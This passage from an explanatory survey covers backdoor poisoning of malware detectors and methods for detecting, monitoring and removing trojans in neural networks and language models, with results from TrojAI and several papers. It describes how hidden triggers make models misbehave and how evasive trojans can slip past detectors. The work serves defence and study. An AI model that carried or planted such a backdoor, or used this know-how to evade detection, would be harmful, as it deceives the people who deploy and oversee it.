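Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the file's feature list and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average list. The defender discards the files with the highest scores, in this case 15% of those labelled harmless.

The table shows the results of attacks on gradient-boosted trees using two triggers that Severi and colleagues could build into real programs. One trigger used unusual combinations of values, and the other resembled ordinary harmless software. Each attack used 6,000 poisoned files, and the training set had 300,000 genuine harmless files.

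| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Genuine harmless files removed | Malware with the trigger detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | None | 0 | 0 | 55.8% |
| Unusual | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Unusual | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 70.6% |
| Unusual | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 66.8% |
| Ordinary-looking | None | 0 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Ordinary-looking | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |
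| Ordinary-looking | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary-looking | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |

When the isolation forest examined only the 32 most important features, it removed every file with the unusual trigger and under 4% of the genuine harmless files. It found about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all the features. Spectral signatures did no better than chance, removing 16% of the poisoned files and 15% of the genuine ones.

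None of the filters worked against the ordinary-looking trigger, but that trigger let through only 17% of the malware. This suggested that an attacker had to choose between a strong trigger and an inconspicuous one, but Utomo and colleagues' results make that less certain. An isolation forest again found nearly all the files with conspicuous triggers, but one inconspicuous trigger had a success rate of 87%, and the isolation forest found none of the files containing it. It is unknown whether this would hold for real programs.

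Mislabelled files are also hard to filter out. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried six defences, five of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of files in each class. A perfect filter could have removed all the poisoned files, but the attack's success rate fell only from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

Lan and colleagues tested a filter that compares each file's label with those of the most similar files. With 10% of the training set mislabelled, one version raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but lowered the tree models' rate by about as much. With MaMaDroid's features, it reduced detection from 58.9% to 12.1% even when the training data was not poisoned. The filter also failed to reliably protect TikTok, probably because the mislabelled copies were so similar that the filter compared them with one another and found matching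 labels.

### Repairing the model

A developer can instead try to remove the backdoor after training. Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to clean files, then trains the rest a little more on clean data. In Xin and colleagues' test, it reduced the attack's success rate from 95.4% to 88.6% on MalConv and from 21.9% to 14.9% on MalConv2, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *PBP* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors from malware classifiers, notes that researchers have not tested fine-tuning defences enough at realistically low poisoning rates.

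Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that a trigger is easier to learn than a program's real features. It looks for files that the network learns unusually quickly, then makes the network unlearn them. It found none of the 320 poisoned files in MalConv's training set and eight in MalConv2's. Accuracy fell to 56% for MalConv and 50% for MalConv2, which is close to guessing because half the test data is malware.

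### Why methods built for images work poorly

Most of these defences come from image recognition, where pictures in the same class tend to look alike and a group with a trigger may stand out. Harmless software lacks this similarity because it includes custom programs, many versions of the same product, and files built with different compilers. Severi and colleagues argue that this variety creates many dense groups of similar files, so a group of poisoned files can look like another product. The direction of greatest variation is also likely to reflect ordinary differences between programs, which would explain why spectral signatures did so badly.

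Some image defences rely on having many classes. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a class that inputs from other classes can be moved into with an unusually small change, but a malware detector usually has only two classes to compare. Other defences assume that inputs can be mixed. STRIP blends a suspect input with clean ones and flags it if the verdict hardly changes, because a trigger may still determine the verdict after blending. Unlike a blend of two photographs, which still looks somewhat like a photograph, a combination of two apps' feature lists may not resemble any real app.

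In Yang, Chen and colleagues' tests, STRIP had an AUC of 0.80 against an ordinary trigger but below 0.49, no better than guessing, against the family-specific one. The AUC of a method that scans the finished network for signs of a trigger also fell, from 0.96 to at most 0.56. Earlier research had found that poisoned image classifiers are easier to evade with altered images, but He and colleagues found that poisoned malware detectors are not necessarily easier to evade with altered files.

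### Checking sources and labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the number of near-copies, and running or manually checking files with doubtful labels, but they did not test these measures. Limiting near-copies seems promising against their own attack, which used up to 100 poisoned files per target. It may help less against the attack by Lan and colleagues, which needed only five. Requiring more antivirus engines to agree on a label would probably help less, since the altered harmless files averaged 13 and 26 detections in the two VirusTotal trials.

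Checking labels does not detect a clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned files are labelled correctly. In Xin and colleagues' sample, only 1% of the poisoned harmless files were flagged by five or more VirusTotal engines. A developer would have to judge whether the source of the files is trustworthy or notice what the poisoned files have in common.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of criminals poisoning a deployed malware detector. The trials on VirusTotal show that outsiders can influence labels, but the researchers put the poisoned files into their own training sets. A company might never select such files for training, or might discard them as duplicates.

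An attacker would also have to plant many files to poison a large training set. In a set of 100 million, 1% is a million files and even 0.1% is 100,000. It is unclear whether the percentages from small experiments apply to collections this large. He and colleagues conclude that backdoor attacks on malware detectors are often impractical because they require the attacker to know an unrealistic amount about the system. But a successful backdoor would barely change a detector's accuracy on ordinary files, so a company could have a poisoned detector without knowing it.

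## Detecting trojans hidden in neural networks

A poisoned malware detector is one kind of trojaned model, and attackers can hide trojans in much the same way in networks that classify images, answer questions or control robots. Many organisations download or buy a finished model and never see its training data, so they cannot filter that data. According to Reese and colleagues, IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on this situation, in which the defender has the model and perhaps a few clean examples, and must decide whether to trust the model.

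An ordinary malware scanner cannot tell whether a neural network contains a trojan. A stored network is a description of its layers and a long list of numbers, the weights. The software that runs it multiplies and adds these numbers in the same way whether the model is clean or trojaned, so a scanner has no malicious instruction to find. The trojan exists only in how the weights combine for certain inputs, and usually no single weight looks wrong. Running the model in a sandbox does not help either, because it makes no suspicious system calls and its inputs there are unlikely to include the trigger. A scanner could recognise an exact copy of a known trojaned model, but changing one weight slightly would defeat this check.

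Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code. Some formats, notably Python's pickle, can hold instructions that run when someone loads the model. Scanners search these files for risky function calls, and some newer formats avoid the problem by storing only data. Protect AI, a security company that scans models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of these were presumably legitimate uses of risky functions, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

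Trojans in the weights seem to be much rarer, or at least nobody has found many. Reese and colleagues report that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only moderately reassuring, because the detectors make errors even on the kinds of trojan their developers expected.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to find a trojan is to reconstruct its trigger from the network's outputs. Neural Cleanse (2019), a defence for image-recognition networks, relies on the fact that a trigger reduces how much a picture must change to be assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Getting a network to assign arbitrary pictures to another class normally takes large changes. If a trojaned network labels any picture with a small yellow square as a speed-limit sign, adding the square is enough.

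For each class $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that moves clean pictures into it:

$$\min_{\mathbf m,\,\boldsymbol\Delta}\;\sum_{\mathbf x} L\big(t,\; f((1-\mathbf m)\odot\mathbf x+\mathbf m\odot\boldsymbol\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\mathbf m\rVert_1$$

The mask $\mathbf m$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines where the patch covers the picture $\mathbf x$, while $\boldsymbol\Delta$ holds the patch's colours. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the patched pictures to class $t$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The search uses gradients, as an evasion attack does.

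The defender then compares the patch sizes $s_t$ of all the classes:

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_k|s_k-\operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

A class with an unusually small patch and an index $a_t$ above 2 is the likely target of a trojan. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the median distance from that value is 5 pixels. A class with a 20-pixel patch then has an index of 80/7.4, or about 10.8, so the network is suspect. The method also gives the defender an approximate trigger to test, which is much better evidence than a score alone.

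Repeating the search for every class takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, spends most of its search time on classes whose patch is already small or is shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two older scanners. Networks that locate several objects in one picture are even harder to scan. Older scanners needed about 50 hours for one such network, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, another TrojAI method, finishes in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising classes and locations early.

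Clean networks cause false alarms because they learn shortcuts of their own. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that associates cows with grass. A small patch that exploits such a "natural trojan" can look just like a planted trigger. A method called Ex-Ray compares the features in the reconstructed patch with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and dismisses the patch if they largely agree. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41%. But attackers can exploit natural trojans too, so a defender may not want to ignore them.

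Trigger inversion can also miss trojans, because it assumes that the trigger is small and stays the same. A photo filter used as a trigger isn't small, since it slightly changes every pixel. Later methods therefore search the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels. One of them, FeatureRE, reached 93% detection accuracy on several kinds of image trojan.

In text, a gradient search for the trigger cannot move from one word to another, because words have no intermediate values as pixels do. PICCOLO, which TrojAI researchers developed for text classifiers, therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. The search rarely recovers the exact trigger, so PICCOLO takes the most likely words and checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 networks,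 about half of them trojaned, its ROC AUC was around 0.9.

### Classifiers that judge other networks

A defender can also treat trojan detection as ordinary supervised learning, with whole networks in place of files. In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the defender trains many clean networks and many trojaned ones with varied triggers, gives each of them the same set of inputs, and records the answers. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the two groups apart:

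$$\min_{\theta,\,\mathbf x_1,\dots,\mathbf x_k}\;\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_i(\mathbf x_1),\dots,f_i(\mathbf x_k)),\,b_i\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is one of the example networks, $b_i$ is 1 if it has a trojan and 0 if not, and $g_\theta$ is the meta-classifier. Training adjusts the inputs $\mathbf x_1,\dots,\mathbf x_k$ along with the meta-classifier, so it finds the inputs for which a network's outputs best reveal whether it has a trojan. These inputs need not contain the trigger, because learning a trojan tends to slightly change a network's outputs on other inputs too.

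Most of TrojAI's meta-classifiers instead examined the weights. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values (which describe the strongest patterns in a matrix), and used them as inputs to gradient-boosted trees or similar models. Another used the weights themselves in a logistic regression, $\hat y=\sigma(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf T+b)$, where $\mathbf T$ lists all the network's weights and $\hat y$ is the estimated probability of a trojan.

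A problem with the second approach is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do exactly the same calculation but have lists of weights that do not match. Sorting the weights within each layer solves this but loses their positions. Sorting raised the ROC AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. It lowered the score for some networks fine-tuned from existing models, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because their units were still in the same order and the positions were informative.

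A trained meta-classifier can check a network for trojans very quickly. Most of the computation goes into training the hundreds of example networks it learns from, which is hardly practical for large language models. A meta-classifier also outputs only a probability, without identifying a trigger that someone could check.

One test of the weights can be run without example networks. If every input with the trigger must end up in one class, the final layer must map an unusually wide range of internal patterns to that class. In many common designs, the weights leading to that class then add up to an abnormally large total, which a standard outlier test can detect. Example networks still help in choosing the threshold, because this total also varies among clean networks.

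### Scores in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI is the largest test of these methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans, in a series of rounds. In each round, they published some of the networks so that teams could develop detectors, then ran the finished detectors on networks they had kept hidden, using machines without internet access.

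The best trigger-inversion methods had ROC AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in the eight rounds from June 2020 to September 2021, which covered image and text classifiers. The table shows the best reported scores in later rounds where Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches.

| Networks | Round | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of text task | January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
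| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-like navigation | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-like navigation, varied layouts | August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of malware's network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

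Neither trigger inversion nor weight analysis was consistently better. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion arguably the most successful method overall, especially for the larger models of the later rounds, but found that weight analysis worked best on small networks. A large network has many weights it does not need for its main task, so a trojan can be spread thinly among them. In an experiment that kept the data and the kind of trigger the same, detection accuracy fell as the networks grew.

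Trojan detection had mixed results on networks used to detect malware. Weight analysis identified trojaned Android malware detectors almost perfectly, and did equally well on trojaned detectors of malicious PDFs in an earlier round (0.99). Both approaches did badly on networks that detect traffic between malware and its operators. Those networks were larger, averaging about 61 megabytes compared with 8 for the Android detectors, but size cannot fully explain the poor results, because trojan detectors did well on much larger networks in other rounds.

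Even a detector with a ROC AUC above 0.9 would be impractical for screening a public repository, where trojaned models are presumably rare. If one model in a thousand had a trojan, and a detector caught 90% of trojaned models with a false positive rate of 10%, fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would actually be trojaned. These detectors are better suited to checking a few models before an organisation uses them for something important, when a person can investigate each alarm.

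### Unfamiliar networks and triggers

NIST warns on its leaderboard page that each score applies only to its own dataset and does not measure how good a detector is in general. The programme's own tests support this warning. The test team ran detectors built for each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors for the February 2021 round did well on that round and the August 2020 round, and reasonably well on the December 2020 round, so exposure to more kinds of network apparently helped.

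Detectors had less trouble with new networks that resembled those they were trained on. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), several teams still met the success criterion on a hidden reserve set that the public leaderboard had not used. In a later round, detectors often did better on the published training networks than on hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the leaderboard's hidden set than on the reserve set. The teams had overfitted their detectors to the training networks, but not to the leaderboard's set through repeated submissions.

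Variety within a round seems to hurt meta-classifiers most. The August 2022 round on object detection used two network designs and one dataset, and logistic regression on the weights scored 0.96. The February 2023 round had more designs and several datasets, and the same method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. ODSCAN, which searches for the trigger, still scored 0.93.

Some detectors did generalise to new triggers or environments. On small clothing classifiers, a detector with sorted weights scored up to 0.99 even when the trojans it learned from had a different trigger from those in the test. For the navigation networks, another detector measured how each part of the scene influences the network's decisions. A clean network treats lava as something to avoid, but a trojaned one may not, whatever the trigger looks like. This detector scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new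 one without any adjustment. It probably transferred well because it detects a consequence of the trojan's purpose rather than a particular pattern in the weights.

### Why language models are harder

Trigger inversion for an image classifier has to consider only one output per class, but a language model has no such list of outputs. A trojan might make the model produce a fixed sentence, insert a security flaw into otherwise correct code, or comply with harmful requests. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied trojans that bias the model for or against a certain subject. The wording of the biased answers varies each time, so a scanner has no single output to search for.

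The possible triggers are even more numerous. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are nearly $10^{45}$ different sequences of ten tokens, and the trigger could appear anywhere in the prompt. A trojan can also respond to a topic, or to any mention of events after a certain date, rather than to a particular phrase. Trying out prompts is therefore very unlikely to reveal the trojan, and there are far too many possible triggers for a gradient search to cover.

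BAIT, which a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed during TrojAI, searches for the trojan's output rather than its trigger. A model that has learned to give a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

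BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word $y_1$. It places the token after a number of ordinary prompts $x$, and calculates the average probability of each possible next token:

$$\bar P(y_t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big]$$

The method starts from each word in the vocabulary and follows the most likely continuations step by step, averaging their probabilities across prompts. If the first word doesn't begin a trojan's output, the best continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages are usually low. If they stay high through a whole sentence, the model has probably memorised that sentence as the output of a trojan. The search needs only one starting point for each word in the vocabulary, rather than one for each possible trigger.

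The developers tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. Its average ROC AUC was 0.98, while five methods adapted to search for a trigger and an output at the same time averaged 0.61. BAIT also had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round and on a revised version of that round, for which the team made no adjustments. A second method, which looks for text the model has memorised unusually strongly, also had a perfect score.

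However, the hidden set had only 12 models. If six were clean, the true false positive rate could be almost 40% even with a perfect score. The trojans also suited BAIT, because each produced a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. In a model trained to describe one politician unfavourably, BAIT would have little fixed text to search for. These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues still call trojans in large language models an unsolved problem.

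### Watching a model while it runs

Some defences check each input or output for signs that a trojan has just become active, instead of trying to decide whether the model has one. This resembles behavioural malware detection and has the same drawback, because the defender learns nothing until somebody uses the trigger.

A network's activations, the numbers it computes in its inner layers while processing an input, may reveal a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded the activations of 40 language models on prompts with and without the trigger. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation when the trojan was inactive from the average when it was active, and used the difference, $\mathbf d$, as a probe. A new input with activation $\mathbf h$ gets the score $\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf h$, which is high if $\mathbf h$ resembles the activations recorded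 when the trojan was active.

For each trojan, the researchers took the probe's ROC AUC at the best layer, which had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. In almost all cases, the signal was about as strong after the fourth layer as at the end, so a monitor could intervene well before the model produces its first word. The test shows that the trojan leaves a clear trace, but not that a defender could find it, because the researchers needed examples of the trigger to build the probe. Choosing the best layer by its test score also makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

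Another monitor, Watch the Weights, does not need the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the monitor compares the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from, to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations most. It then flags inputs whose activations point unusually strongly in one of these directions. In published tests, it stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%.

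*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works without the model's weights or activations. It builds on the observation that a trojaned model has usually been trained on its target sentence far more often than on any other answer. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples contain the sentence and training makes three passes through them, the model is trained on it 3,000 times, compared with three times for an ordinary answer. The model therefore produces the sentence with almost no uncertainty.

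In ordinary text, a language model regularly reaches points where several words would fit, and the probability of the most likely one drops. ConfGuard looks for long runs without such a drop. It counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99, resets the count whenever the probability is lower, and stops the answer if the count exceeds ten. This adds almost no delay.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models, with three datasets and five kinds of trigger. They report that it detected nearly 100% of the trojans' outputs in most cases, with very few false positives. A simpler check, based on how predictable the whole text was, detected 89% of them on one dataset but also flagged 53% of ordinary answers.

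ConfGuard's main test used a fixed system command as the trojan's output, the easiest kind for it to recognise. If a trojan instead changes the attitude expressed in the model's output or makes it comply with forbidden requests, the wording varies, and the token probabilities should drop as they do in normal text. False alarms might also be more common when a clean model's output is naturally predictable, such as when it quotes a law or repeats a standard block of code.

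### Comparing a model with its original

Many trojaned language models would probably start as a public model that somebody fine-tunes and republishes. A defender can then compare the republished model with the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods for doing this, based on the models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the probabilities they give to each next word.

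The most successful method in their test starts with the difference between the two sets of weights, $\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}$. From this, it takes a few directions $\mathbf v$ that fine-tuning changed most strongly in each layer $\ell$, and translates them into words:

$$\text{word scores}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf v)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates the average effect of a change in layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and $W_U$ is the part of the model that turns the final layer into scores for words. Without $J_\ell$, the method would treat a direction from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers left it unchanged. If the trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of words ranked by score.

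Petrowitsch and colleagues built five trojans into Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. One made the model give a fixed reply, and another made it express a negative view of one person. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 tests in total. In 11 of them, the method's first ten words included one that described the trojan's behaviour.

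Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the 92% score as a way to compare methods. It is not a detection rate, because they knew which word to look for, while a real defender would have to recognise it among many lists of words, most of them unrelated to a trojan. The test also gives no false positive rate for clean models. The researchers think a person or another language model could use the lists as a starting point.

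They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two results only looked like detections. In one, a method ranked the trigger first or second for some trojaned models, but just as high for the controls. The method had identified text that the model learned to recognise, which is useful but does not prove that the model does anything harmful in response. Earlier research had mostly compared a trojaned model only with its original, so it could not show whether a method had detected a trojan or ordinary fine-tuning.

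Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a different kind of comparison. They found that a model that already has a trojan learns a second one more easily than a clean model does. Their test gives the suspect model and a clean reference model a set of made-up triggers with harmful answers, and measures how badly each predicts the answers. The suspect model counts as trojaned if

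$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\tau$ a threshold. The test takes the same short time however large the vocabulary is. It does need a reference model known to be clean, and it could presumably mistake other fine-tuning for a trojan, for instance if somebody had trained a model on offensive text for legitimate research.

Someone who trains a network and knows how a detector works can often adapt a trojan to avoid it, so the competition described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* had a separate track for evasive trojans. No method in Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison withstood every such adaptation.

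### Trojans that no efficient test can find

There is also a theoretical limit. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some trojans that no efficient algorithm can detect, provided that certain widely accepted assumptions in cryptography are true. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

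$$\big|\Pr[D(f_{\text{clean}})=1]-\Pr[D(f_{\text{trojaned}})=1]\big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the secret key. Any such test therefore raises an alarm almost equally often for clean and trojaned models.

The theorem has two parts, which cover different defenders. The first applies to any classifier, but only if the defender can only submit inputs and read the answers. Its trigger works like a digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the secret key, so the defender cannot find any input on which the trojaned model and the original disagree. A defender who could inspect the model might still notice the part that checks signatures.

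The second part gives a much stronger guarantee, which holds even when the defender has the complete model and its training data. However, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of learning, mainly random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The dishonest trainer draws those random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

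The theorem shows that no efficient detector can find every possible trojan, so a clean result can never be a general proof of safety. It does not show that trojans in today's image classifiers or language models are undetectable. Those networks learn all their layers, and the trojans in TrojAI came from ordinary poisoned training, which often leaves traces. The theorem also does not rule out other protections. In the second part, the trainer cheats only in choosing random numbers, and a customer could prevent this by supplying the numbers and checking their use.

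### Making a trojan harmless without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a trojan exists. Goldwasser and other colleagues developed this reply to the theorem in 2024, for models that are supposed to compute fairly simple functions. Suppose the correct function is linear and gives 0 for an input of 0. Then, for any random $\mathbf r$,

$$f(\mathbf x)=f(\mathbf x+\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf r)$$

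If the model is meant to compute a linear function, the defender can protect a suspicious input $\mathbf x$ by choosing a random $\mathbf r$, running the model on $\mathbf x+\mathbf r$ and on $\mathbf r$, and subtracting the second output from the first. The result is still correct, and because both inputs look random, neither is likely to contain the trigger. The trojan remains in the model, undetected, but an attacker can no longer activate it. Recognising a traffic sign or answering a question is not a linear function, and nobody has a similar guarantee for large networks.

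Practical methods instead try to remove the trojan by changing the model. One of TrojAI's methods, selective amnesia, first retrains the network on clean examples with random labels, which erases both the trojan and the network's ability to do its proper task. It then retrains the network on a small number of correctly labelled examples, which restores that ability but not the trojan, because none of the examples contain the trojan.

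TrojAI measured such methods by their fidelity, which combines the reduction in the trigger's success rate $A$ with the share of ordinary performance $C$ that remains:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A method that removes the trojan completely and does no damage scores 1. One team came close for image classifiers with a second network trained to correct the classifier's activations by comparing them with those from 300 reference pictures. Triggers then succeeded 7% of the time, and the trojaned classifiers were 96% accurate on ordinary pictures. The team trained this correction on classifiers with known trojans, so it may work less well on unfamiliar ones.

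The results for language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for NIST's example program. After the best entry treated the models, triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another team reduced this to 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

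Rachapudi and colleagues report better figures for BackFlush, a more recent method that teaches the model additional material and then makes it forget that material, which seems to disrupt existing trojans as well. They report that triggers then worked about 1% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 99%. Their triggers were typing errors, repeated words, unusual patterns and phrases, each linked to a particular output. Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations with trojans that bias the model's opinions, and tried two defences. Both could suppress the trojans, but only with a substantial loss of general ability or much more computation.

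All these success rates come from experiments in which researchers planted the trojan themselves, so they could test the trigger again after treatment. A defender who treats a suspicious model without finding a trigger cannot run this test, and so cannot tell whether the treatment worked or whether the model ever contained a trojan.
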